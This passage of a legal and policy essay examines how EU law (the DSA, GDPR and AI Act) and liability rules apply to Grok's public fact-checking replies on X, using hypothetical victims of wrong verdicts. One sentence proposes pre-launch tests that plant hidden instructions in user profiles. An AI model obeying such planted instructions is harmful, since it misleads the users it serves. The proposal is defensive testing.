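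X could easily collect enough replies. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it would need a random sample of roughly 1,825 replies (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). A sample of that size in each of the EU's 24 official languages would total about 43,800 replies, fewer than Grok's estimated daily output of fact-checks in autumn 2025, though X might need weeks to collect enough in the smaller languages. Deciding which replies are wrong would be harder, because even professional fact-checkers often disagree. X would therefore need several reviewers for each reply and would have to report how often they disagreed.

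A random sample would also contain few of the replies that reach a large audience. X should check those separately, since it knows which ones they are.

Staff could do some of this work before a launch. They could replay the first hours of past crises, using only the posts and articles available at the time. They could also ask the same question a hundred times to see how often the answer changes, put hidden instructions in user profiles, and test whether one employee can alter the prompt without approval. The 2025 incidents suggest the last test would have been especially useful.

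### The objection that regulators would police truth

Critics say that "systemic risk" is too vague to enforce fairly. The law does not specify how many wrong verdicts make a risk systemic, or how much damage to civic discourse is too much. A company may not learn where the limit is until the Commission proposes a fine.

X made a similar complaint when the European Commission accused it of breaking other parts of the DSA. X called the wording vague and said there was no case law or substantive guidance. The Commission replied that companies have to work out their duties under a new law from the day it applies, although it counted the law's novelty in X's favour when setting the fine. The rules in that dispute were fairly specific, so the complaint has more force against Article 34.

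The regulators' overview has not removed the uncertainty. HIIG's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique from a Berlin research institute, says the overview should have explained more clearly how its sources informed its different parts. A company reading the overview cannot easily tell what kind of evidence persuaded the regulators.

Defenders of the term can answer that a fixed list would soon be out of date. When the DSA became law in 2022, users were not yet tagging chatbots under viral posts. Under the DSA, X also describes the risk and picks the safeguards first, and the Commission then examines whether X's reasoning and evidence are adequate.

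A more serious objection is that the Commission could end up deciding what is true. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that US officials have criticised the DSA as online censorship. The usual reply is that Articles 34 and 35 concern platforms' systems. They don't give the Commission the power to declare a particular verdict false, and they also require platforms to protect freedom of expression. In the TikTok case, for example, the Commission could criticise endless repetition without judging whether any video was accurate.

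This reply is only partly convincing for a fact-checking bot, because calculating an error rate requires deciding which answers were wrong. If the Commission rejected X's figures because it distrusted the reviewers, it would come close to ruling on the disputed facts. The Commission also has a stake in the answers, since people ask Grok about claims concerning the EU. A company facing a large fine might train its bot to avoid such questions or to give answers that officials like, even if nobody ordered it to.

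The Commission can do much of this supervision without taking a side in the dispute. If the AI gives two contradictory answers to the same question about a video, they cannot both be right, so the Commission can count contradictions. It can also check whether replies cite their sources, how quickly staff correct errors they have admitted, and whether changes to the prompt were reviewed. To measure accuracy, it could insist on cases that later evidence has settled, such as where a video was filmed. If X published the sample of cases, outsiders could challenge the reviewers' judgements. On political claims that remain disputed, the Commission would do better to measure only consistency and procedure.

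### The Commission's cases against X

None of the Commission's known decisions concerns the accuracy of Grok's verdicts. The three investigations below are at different stages.

| Investigation | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, opened December 2023 | Illegal content, Community Notes and, since an extension, the Grok-based recommender system | No decision known |
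| Design and transparency, opened December 2023 | Blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data | €120 million in fines, now before the EU's General Court |
| Grok, opened January 2026 | Risks from building Grok into X, particularly sexualised images | Still open |

#### Community Notes and the 2023 proceedings

X had not submitted its first risk report when the duties took effect on 28 August 2023, so the Commission wrote to ask it about elections and civic discourse. X submitted the report on 14 September. In December, the Commission opened formal proceedings under several articles, partly to examine whether Community Notes worked well enough against information manipulation in the EU.

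The answer matters because X relies on the notes as a safeguard. X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024) devotes a section to them in its chapter on risk factors and controls. But when the Commission fined X two years later, it ruled only on the parts of the case that did not involve Articles 34 and 35. No finding about Community Notes is publicly known. Meanwhile, the system has changed so much that an answer based on the volunteers of 2023 would barely apply to today's notes, which are mostly AI-written.

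#### The €120 million decision

The December 2025 decision was the first time the Commission had found a platform in breach of the DSA. It imposed three fines:

- €45 million for the blue checkmark, which X sold as a sign of a "verified" account without reliably checking who was behind it
- €35 million for an advertising archive that people could not properly search
- €40 million for denying researchers access to public data

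The fine over data access is the most relevant to Grok. In 2023, X ended a programme that had given academics free data. The Commission found that the replacement had overly strict entry conditions, low data limits and slow procedures. It also found that X's terms prohibited researchers from scraping public posts. These restrictions affected everyone who wanted to study systemic risks on X, including the effects of an AI that judges posts.

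The Commission required a plan to fix the advertising archive and data access, with an independent audit of the results. On 15 July 2026, it approved a plan from X, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). If X follows the decision, qualified researchers will get public data free and without undue delay, and X's terms will no longer stop them from collecting it themselves. This access could do more for outside scrutiny of Grok than anything else the Commission has done.

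The decision also bears on who would pay a fine over Grok. X had told the Commission that the Dublin company would have exclusive authority over the service in the EU. The Commission looked instead at who actually controlled the business, noting, for example, that Musk had personally announced the changes to the checkmarks. It concluded that the "provider" of X was a single economic unit made up of the Dublin company, two parent companies and Musk, and it made them jointly liable for the fines. One of the parents was X.AI Holdings, which at the time owned both X and the company that makes Grok. On this approach, the platform and the operator could not avoid a fine by blaming each other.

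X argued that only the Dublin company had received the designation and that the rest of Musk's businesses had nothing to do with the alleged breaches. It has asked the General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesperson told the Associated Press that the Commission had a solid case and would defend it. If the judges reject the idea of a single economic unit, the Commission may find it harder to hold the parent companies responsible in the Grok case as well.

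#### The Grok inquiry

The Commission had asked X about AI content before opening a case on Grok. In March 2024, it requested information on the risks of spreading AI-generated material. In September 2025, it asked about antisemitic posts @grok had made that summer, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Neither request is known to have led to a finding.

Sexualised images prompted the formal investigation. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, lists the risks as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. It doesn't mention civic discourse, elections or fact-checking.

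The inquiry could still affect Grok's verdicts, because the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that these features include giving users context on posts. The Commission could decide whether X needed to file a report before deploying Grok without checking the accuracy of any replies. If it finds that a report was required, X will find it hard to argue that the public replies were exempt.

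The Commission used the DSA partly because it had few alternatives. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force, so the Commission could not act directly against the chatbot. It could, however, act against X for adding the chatbot without a proper assessment.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is taking part because X's EU company is in Dublin, IT-Online reports. The Commission can request more information, conduct interviews and inspect X's premises. Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found a breach, and Vergnolle still described the investigation as unfinished on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle sees it as a test of the whole system, arguing that if the Commission cannot act against plainly illegal content, it will struggle with contested subjects such as disinformation.

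### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

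With the designation, the Commission accepted that a service that writes answers can count as a search engine, even though a traditional search engine returns links to other people's pages. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that ChatGPT qualified because the law should look at what a service does for its users.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It will have to assess how ChatGPT's answers could affect elections and civic discourse, although most of those answers appear in private conversations. X will then find it even harder to justify its silence about a chatbot that answers in public.

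Grok's separate app and website may be too small for a designation of their own. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, apparently worldwide, so they would have reached the threshold only if more than half of those users were in the EU. X's designation already covers Grok's replies on X.

### The AI Act's rule on text that informs the public

Article 50 of the AI Act adds a narrower duty. A company that uses AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, though it gave providers of existing systems a few more months to meet a related duty to mark AI output in a way that software can detect.

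The company doesn't have to disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Nobody reviews Grok's replies beforehand, so this exception doesn't apply to them. The company probably meets the disclosure duty anyway, because the replies come from an account that people know to be a chatbot. The rule would not help in the case of the airport video, since a clearly labelled answer can still be wrong.

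AI-written Community Notes are a less certain case, but the exception probably does not apply to them, so readers should be told that AI wrote them. Although the volunteers' ratings are arguably a form of human review, the raters work under pseudonyms and none of them takes editorial responsibility for the text.

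## How an injured person can get a verdict corrected

A person harmed by a wrong Grok verdict can reply to the bot, report the reply to X, appeal X's decision, complain to a regulator or go to court. The remedies these channels offer depend mainly on whether the verdict breaks the law, and most wrong verdicts don't.

Marta and Jonas are two hypothetical people in Germany. A user replies to a viral video of a woman kicking a dog and asks Grok who the woman is. Grok wrongly names Marta, a teacher. Jonas filmed a flood in his town and posted the video with the correct date and place. When a user asks whether it is real, Grok answers that the claim is false because the footage is old and comes from another country. Jonas's post stays online, and Grok doesn't accuse him of lying.

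| Channel | What Marta can get | What Jonas can get | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to Grok | A new answer, perhaps an apology | A new answer | About a minute |
| Reporting the reply to X | Removal, if the illegality is clear | Probably nothing | No fixed deadline |
| X's internal complaint system | A second decision, supervised by staff | Disputed | No fixed deadline |
| Out-of-court body | A decision that does not bind X | Disputed | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases |
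| Data protection authority | An order to correct or erase the statement | Little | More than a year in several known cases |
| Court | A binding order | Usually nothing | About seven weeks in the Hamburg case |

### Replying to Grok

Replying to Grok is the fastest option, although Marta and Jonas may have to subscribe first because X limits free accounts. Grok may apologise and give a corrected answer, or it may repeat the mistake. Either way, the original answer stays up and the new one appears further down the thread.

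Jonas may find it worth asking Grok again, because a second answer that accepts his video gives later readers a reason to doubt the first. Marta takes a bigger risk by asking, because her question draws attention to the accusation and Grok may repeat her name. She should first save the reply's web address and a screenshot, since deleting the reply would also remove her evidence.

Article 12 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, also requires X to give users a way to contact it that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. X therefore cannot make Grok the only channel for complaints about Grok. But Article 12 sets no deadline for an answer.

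### Reporting the reply and appealing

Article 16 lets anyone, with or without an X account, notify X of content they consider illegal. Marta's notice has to explain why the reply is illegal, give its exact web address and her contact details, and confirm that she believes her statements are accurate. X must acknowledge the notice, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" manner, and tell her the result and how to challenge it. It must also tell her if it used software to process the notice or make the decision.

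Under the hosting exemption, a notice gives X knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice containing only a denial may not be enough, but one with proof that Marta was teaching in another city at the time probably would be.

If X leaves the reply up, Article 20 gives Marta at least six months to file a free internal complaint. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which cannot be fully automated. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally. That figure covers many platforms and includes removed posts and suspended accounts, so it is weak evidence of how X would handle a complaint about its own chatbot.

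Under Article 21, Marta can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, at little or no cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide. X must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

Some dispute settlement bodies do not handle disputes about X. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the certified bodies, and its entries for User Rights and Appeals Centre Europe include several social networks but not X. Another German body, Platform Control, was due to cover all very large online platforms from May 2026, including disputes about content that is illegal under German law.

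Results from other platforms give Marta some idea of what to expect. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), decisions took 65 days on average. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of all its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Marta has an advantage because anyone can read a public Grok reply without X's help.

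Even if the injured person wins, X may leave the reply up. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that people who went to User Rights in 2025 got the action they wanted 69% of the time from TikTok, 53% from LinkedIn, and less than 7% from Meta's platforms.

### Whether Jonas has anything to appeal

The DSA's appeal rights cover a platform's decisions about content, but X may not have made one about Jonas's video. Article 17 requires a platform to give users reasons when it restricts what they post because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, cutting off payments and suspending an account. Articles 20 and 21 let users challenge much the same decisions.

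On a narrow reading, Grok's verdict is just a comment. Jonas's video is still online, people can still share it, and X has not said that the video breaks any rule. Platforms could hardly offer a formal appeal against every critical reply.

A broader reading is based on the effect on Jonas. Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of a post, "regardless of why or how" the platform imposed them. If X's software uses Grok's judgement to rank his video lower or deny him advertising money, Jonas has suffered a kind of harm that Article 17 lists. The appeal rights also protect users from a platform's power over their speech, and the group uses some of that power when its official chatbot calls a post false.

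The narrow reading fits better when the verdict has no further consequences, because X doesn't impose a restriction when readers stop trusting a post. The broader reading is convincing if X acts on the verdict, though X could still argue that it demoted the video for low quality and not for breaking its terms. Jonas would struggle to find out whether X demoted the video, because the obvious way to learn about a demotion is a statement of reasons, which X will send only if it accepts that Article 17 applies.

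He could report Grok's reply as illegal and appeal if X refused to remove it, but he would probably lose, because a mistaken verdict about a flood breaks no law. If he often filed such reports, X would have to warn him and then stop processing his notices for a time. Many users misjudge what Article 21 covers. Eder and colleagues found that User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside the article's scope.

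X could also object that Grok's reply falls outside Article 20, but Marta's appeal should survive. Part of the article refers to information "provided by the recipients", meaning users, and a court may treat the reply as X's own content. But the part about decisions taken after a notice has no such limit. Raising the objection would also undermine X's claim to the hosting exemption.

Neither person can be sure of enforcing these rights in court. Peers noted in October 2026 that the case law had not settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA. The European Commission can act against a badly designed complaint system, but slowly. It criticised Meta's reporting and complaint tools in October 2025 and accepted binding commitments from the company on 30 November 2026, according to *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.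 Meta then had four months to carry them out.

### What data protection law adds

The GDPR gives Marta a separate claim that doesn't depend on a moderation decision. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have false data about themselves corrected. A company normally has one month to respond to a correction request. After the Russmedia ruling, X could not rely on the hosting exemption to defeat the claim. The GDPR helps Jonas much less, because Grok's statement is about where a video came from. He would have a better argument if Grok had called him a liar by name.

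It is not completely settled whether an AI's invention about a real person counts as personal data. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Marta should be able to meet that test, because a fact-checking reply is presented as fact.

A general warning that the AI can make mistakes would probably not satisfy the accuracy rule. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes a task force of European data protection authorities, which found OpenAI's transparency measures useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

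So far, complaints about false chatbot statements have brought few clear corrections. In an early Polish case, ChatGPT generated inaccurate information about a man, who asked OpenAI to correct it. UODO, Poland's data protection authority, noted that OpenAI had not done so. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Poland ChatGPT faces complaint for alleged privacy violations*, the man said that OpenAI first blocked requests that mentioned him, which he had not asked for, and then told him it could not correct the errors.

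The privacy organisation noyb has brought two similar complaints. The first, filed in April 2024, concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth. Christakis presumes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that this was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. The complaint moved from Austria to Ireland, where it was still pending 19 months after filing, according to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is much closer to Marta's situation. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. The Irish regulator still had not decided that complaint 20 months after it was filed.

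Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the many rules the regulator found OpenAI had broken. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

Much of the delay can come from regulators. In a case about access to data, a person complained to the Dutch data protection authority about OpenAI in October 2023. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that the Dutch authority took six months to transfer the complaint to Ireland. The Commission then took almost six more months to write to OpenAI, which first replied within three weeks. The case closed in spring 2025.

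Marta's complaint would probably end up in Ireland as well, because X's European company is in Dublin. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into that company in February 2026 over sexualised images made through the @Grok account, according to the IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026). That inquiry doesn't cover false text, but it shows the regulator is willing to examine how Grok handles personal data on X.

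Four Canadian regulators examined how OpenAI corrects false statements by ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that OpenAI first checks that the information concerns the person complaining and that ChatGPT produced it. If OpenAI cannot correct the error, it puts the person's details on a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers. This process can fail for people with common names, because OpenAI may be unable to verify whom a statement is about.

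During the investigation, OpenAI added another method, which can steer ChatGPT to search the web for current information before answering questions about someone who has requested a correction. This could help Marta if a newspaper had cleared her name, but not if the search mostly found posts accusing her.

Grok's public replies are easier to correct than the model itself, because X can delete or label a post without retraining Grok. Preventing Grok from repeating the accusation is harder.

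### Going to court

For Marta, a German court may be faster and more effective than a regulator. In Campact's case, the Hamburg court issued its injunction 48 days after Grok's reply and, unlike a recommendation, it was backed by the threat of a fine. But she would have to pay a lawyer first. In the United States, she might wait much longer. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 and needed nine months just to get past the first motion to dismiss.

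Jonas would usually have no claim in either country, because Grok didn't accuse him of faking the video.

### Why deletion is not correction

If X deletes the reply that named Marta, people who open the thread later won't see the accusation. But those who have already read it won't learn that Grok was wrong, and screenshots will stay in circulation.

Grok could easily wrongly name Marta in more than one reply, because many people may ask about the same viral video. Her notice has to give X the location of each reply, and she may not find them all. Grok may also name her again in different words when the next person asks, particularly if its search finds posts that repeat its earlier accusation.

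Deletion would help Jonas even less. His readers need to hear that the video is genuine, and a missing reply doesn't tell them that.

The Hamburg order had a similar limit, since Grok afterwards mentioned its mistake about Campact only when journalists asked.

### Telling readers about an error

X could put a visible correction on a wrong reply, with a link to the evidence. This would take little technical work, since X already attaches Community Notes to posts, but staff would have to decide which complaints were right. A correction would help Jonas by telling readers that his video is genuine. For Marta, leaving the original text visible would repeat the accusation, so X could replace it with a statement that Grok had identified the wrong person, without naming her.

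The effect of Community Notes on reposts suggests that visible corrections work, but those notes appeared on the misleading posts. A correction on a Grok reply would reach only people who reopened the thread or first saw it later.

X would have to notify people who read the verdict before it was corrected. In 2023, Twitter began alerting people who had liked, retweeted or replied to a post when a Community Note later appeared on it. The same rule would miss most readers of Grok's replies, because few react to them. X would need to alert everyone who had seen the reply, which requires a record of what each person viewed. An alert could also remind people of an accusation they had barely noticed, and it would miss anyone who saw only a screenshot elsewhere.

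### Keeping records and requiring sources

A permanent log would keep the inputs behind each verdict, including the prompt and model version. Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If each record took 200 kilobytes, the 314,000 replies that Grok wrote each day in autumn 2025 would take up about 63 gigabytes, excluding images and video. Staff could use the log to find out why Grok named Marta and to look for other replies with the same mistake.

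A log doesn't correct anything by itself, and it would preserve the false accusation along with posts users had since deleted. Keeping it forever would be hard to reconcile with data protection law, so keeping it for a fixed period with restricted access is more realistic. xAI's incomplete public prompt archive is the closest anyone has come to trying this with Grok.

Requiring an AI to cite sources would let readers check its answers, but replies would be slower and some questions would go unanswered. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts tested ChatGPT's older models, they found that one gave no sources and another gave them inconsistently. OpenAI has since added a search feature that links to specific pages.

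But a link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the answer, as the Munich case against Google showed. A better rule would require software to confirm that a source names the person and supports the allegation before Grok accuses anyone. This could protect Marta from an invented accusation, but not from one a website had already published. Jonas's case is harder, because a new video may have no reliable written source.

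### Declining to answer and human review

Grok could decline to identify strangers or to judge footage in the first hours of a crisis. This would take little effort and prevent many serious errors, but it would also block some correct answers. Readers may also take a refusal to mean that something is wrong with the post.

OpenAI's blocklist is a narrower version of this remedy. It can stop a false statement from reappearing, but it can also hide accurate information. The company has therefore developed a way to block only particular details about a public figure. X could use a similar filter to stop Grok from linking Marta to the dog video while letting it answer other questions about her.

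Villanueva proposes sending highly viral claims about conflicts to a human operator when users ask whether they are true. Until the operator has checked the claim, Grok could delay its answer or warn that it is uncertain. Villanueva admits that platforms would struggle to identify these claims and send them to operators in real time. But some platforms already make similar decisions. Meta, for example, has a formal protocol for responding to crises.

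The cost would depend on how many claims need review. If 1% of Grok's roughly 68,000 daily fact-checking replies in autumn 2025 had each needed 15 minutes of human work, the total would have been 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. One decision about a viral video could apply to hundreds of questions, but a major war would require far more reviewers, working in many languages.

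Human reviewers would still make mistakes, and Villanueva's plan would do little for Marta or Jonas unless X treated a false identification or a local flood as urgent.

Villanueva emphasizes a second proposal even more strongly, to stop presenting chatbots as tools for establishing authenticity. X could change its advertising and the wording around Grok with little technical work. But public tagging is part of a paid subscription, so X has a commercial reason to keep encouraging it. Users who already ask "is this true?" also may not change their habits.

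### Independent error audits

The DSA's annual audits could include an outside check of Grok's verdicts and report the results for accusations against private people separately. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the regulators in Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as maths and history but had never checked the general accuracy of their statements about individuals. OpenAI later introduced tests that include biographies of notable people. Such tests could miss errors about someone like Marta, about whom there is little reliable information online.

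Auditors would need access to the company's logs and enough reviewers to judge the answers, so audits are one of the more expensive remedies. An annual audit would also come too late to correct a particular reply. But auditors could test whether the other remedies work, for example by asking Grok about corrected cases again and counting how often it repeats the original error.

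## Who should answer for a wrong verdict

Corrections, logs and audits cost money and don't prevent every error, so someone has to pay for them and for the harm that remains. At least six people or companies can contribute to a wrong verdict on X, and the law could hold any of them responsible.

### Six candidates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have foreseen it and was free to act differently. The table applies the first two conditions to each candidate and adds what each one gains, since it seems unfair for a company to profit from an activity while strangers bear the losses.

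| Candidate | What they could know | What they control | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Which posts and replies are spreading, and what people complain about | Ranking, labels, deletion and who can tag Grok | Advertising and subscription income |
| Model's developer | How often the model fails in tests | Training and the model itself | A more widely used product |
| Operator of the account | What the search found and which instructions applied | Instructions, search, extra checks and when to decline | Subscribers and publicity |
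| User who asked | The post, and their own reason for asking | The wording of the question | An answer, or support in an argument |
| Author of the post | Often, where the claim came from | The original claim | Attention, sometimes advertising money |
| Person who reposts the verdict | Usually only what the reply says | How far the copy spreads | Attention |

The three company roles have by far the most control. The post's author should answer for the original claim, but could hardly foresee an error that Grok adds to it. Someone who reposts a verdict in good faith has done little wrong, unlike someone who keeps sharing it after learning it is false.

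In 2010, an Italian judge convicted three Google executives over an uploaded video of students assaulting a disabled person, though an appeals court later acquitted them. Some commentators thought it immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage caused by a profitable business. Critics of the verdict answered that no platform could realistically approve every upload. Their objection is weaker for Grok, because the company's own software writes each reply and could check it before posting.

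In Nover's *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that whoever deploys the technology is generally liable. That company may then have a claim against the one that built the model. The position in England seems similar. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), English law does not give operators and publishers of AI the protection it gives mere hosts of users' content.

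### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in the 1990s. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, although many people involved could have acted differently.

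Common ownership removes part of this problem on X. The companies behind the network, the model and the account gain little by blaming one another, because the same parent company bears the cost whichever of them pays. An injured person therefore has less reason to care how they divide the blame.

A plaintiff still has to sue the right legal entity. The person who posted the claim, the person who asked Grok about it and the websites Grok consulted are all outside the corporate group. Even the group's own staff may struggle to find the cause of a faulty reply, as xAI's did after Grok posted hateful replies in July 2025.

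### What the companies' terms say

X's contract with its users makes the users responsible. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that, from 15 January 2026, the terms would better reflect users' responsibility for what they post and create, including prompts and outputs. The clause covers "any inputs, prompts, outputs, and/or information obtained or created through the Services", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026). X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) adds that, since 9 October, users have also been responsible for their use of features that act autonomously on their behalf.

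On a literal reading, a person who asks "Is this true?" is responsible for an answer that they did not write and could not see before it was public. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X took a similar position when Grok produced illegal sexual images, blaming the people who had prompted it and threatening them with suspension. Blaming the user makes more sense in that case, because someone who requests an illegal image knows what they are asking for, whereas someone who asks whether a video is real usually doesn't know what Grok will say.

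The terms for Grok's separate app go further. SpaceXSI gives users ownership of the output and, outside Europe, requires them to cover the company's losses if their use of Grok leads to a claim. It also excludes liability for reputational harm as far as the law allows, and tells users that they "should not rely on Output as the truth". This warning is awkward because the related service on X answers questions about what is true.

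These contract terms don't bind outsiders. Marta, the teacher whom Grok wrongly identified, never agreed that the person who asked about her would take the blame, and a contract between two parties can't remove a third person's right to sue. At most, the company could pay Marta and then try to recover the money from the person who asked. An indemnity clause like SpaceXSI's is based on the assumption that outsiders may have valid claims, since otherwise the company would have little to recover.

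Marta's position is less clear if she has an X account. Outside Europe, X could argue that she accepted its Texas courts, its deadlines for suing and its liability cap, which is $100 or the amount the user has paid, according to ConductAtlas. A court might answer that a stranger's question about her had nothing to do with her use of X. As a user in Germany, she would still keep the protections of German law that a contract cannot waive.

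X's dispute clauses also cover the group's AI business and other SpaceX companies. SpaceXSI's terms likewise cover X, so the group jointly restricts its users' lawsuits.

A disclaimer can still weaken an outsider's defamation case indirectly. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, a disclaimer doesn't defeat the claim if a reasonable reader would still take the AI's answer as fact, but it may make judges and juries doubt that the answer caused much harm.

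### Four possible rules

#### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for every false verdict that damaged someone's reputation, however careful its staff had been. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) defended strict liability in general against the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is liable only for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. They wanted courts to ask who was in the best position to compare these costs and act on the result. For a Grok reply, this is the operator, because only the operator can see the errors and the instructions and know what a better check would cost.

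Strict liability also spares the injured person having to find a mistake inside a system they cannot inspect. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* argues that a person who is liable only for carelessness pays nothing for accidents that happen despite proper care, and may therefore do too much of a risky activity. Strict liability would make the operator consider both how carefully Grok answers and whether it should answer certain questions at all.

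Among writers on AI defamation, Nina Brown comes closest to this position. Another review on Jotwell describes her work as a product-liability approach. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that strict product liability would make a developer pay for harm from a defective model without proof of fault.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to strict liability for AI errors. On matters of public concern, even a private plaintiff has to prove negligence, and most viral posts probably concern such matters. After Walters, the law firm Benesch also concluded that courts seemed unwilling to impose what would amount to strict liability. European lawmakers would be freer to try it.

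#### Liability for negligence

The operator would pay only if it had failed to take a reasonable precaution. In *Large Libel Models*, an article on American defamation law, Eugene Volokh tentatively supports this rule by comparing a chatbot that spreads falsehoods to a badly designed product. Jane Bambauer has examined similar duties of care for AI errors that lead to physical harm.

This rule rewards companies for taking care and doesn't punish them for errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented. But the injured person has to show which precaution was missing, and the evidence is in the company's logs. Volokh also doubts that juries are good at telling strong expert evidence from weak. Lawmakers could solve part of this by requiring the company to prove which checks it ran, and by letting a court assume that it skipped any check it has no record of.

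#### Liability only after notice

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh's main proposal is "notice-and-blocking". The injured person would notify the company of the false statement and supply evidence. Staff would add the statement to a list of blocked assertions, and a separate program would check the model's answers against the list before anyone sees them. The company would have to take reasonable steps, but not catch every new wording. If it ignored the complaint, it could be liable for repetitions.

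A bookshop can be liable for a libellous book once someone has told it about the libel. Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, since they also create the programs that write the falsehoods. But if a credible newspaper reported an accusation and the person accused denies it, he thinks the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right.

This rule requires relatively little of the company and gives it a clear task. But it does nothing about the first publication, which on X may already be the most widely read.

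#### Immunity with public oversight

The last rule would protect the company from private lawsuits and leave a regulator to supervise the system as a whole. Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, defends immunity by arguing that users should bear the legal responsibility because the output depends entirely on what they request. Villanueva argues for regulatory oversight but does not endorse immunity. He thinks the problem lies in how the system is designed and goes far beyond any single bad post.

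Volokh thinks another argument for immunity is perhaps the strongest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* likens an AI's answer to a police tip, which is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because somebody will investigate. Volokh rejects the comparison because many people won't investigate. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice can choose another doctor, and enough such decisions could ruin an innocent doctor's practice.

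Baughman (2026) warns in *Defamation by chatbot* that immunity would create an "accountability vacuum". The victim of an ordinary online libel can at least try to sue the person who wrote it, but when an AI invents the accusation, there is no human author to sue. The regulator in this fourth rule would solve only part of this problem, because it could fine the company but would not normally compensate the victim.

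A lawmaker can also combine these rules. *Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes more liability for developers after notice, a negligence standard for companies that deploy AI, and liability for users who know that a statement is false or recklessly ignore the possibility. On X, the same group would owe both the developer's and the deployer's duties.

### Three cases

The rules differ most when applied to particular errors. The first case is Marta's. In the second, Grok says a fake video of a destroyed airport is genuine. In the third, a tenant angry with his landlord asks Grok to remind everyone why the landlord went to prison. The landlord has never been to prison, but Grok replies that he served two years for fraud.

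| Rule | Marta | War footage | The landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | The operator pays | Nobody can claim | The operator pays |
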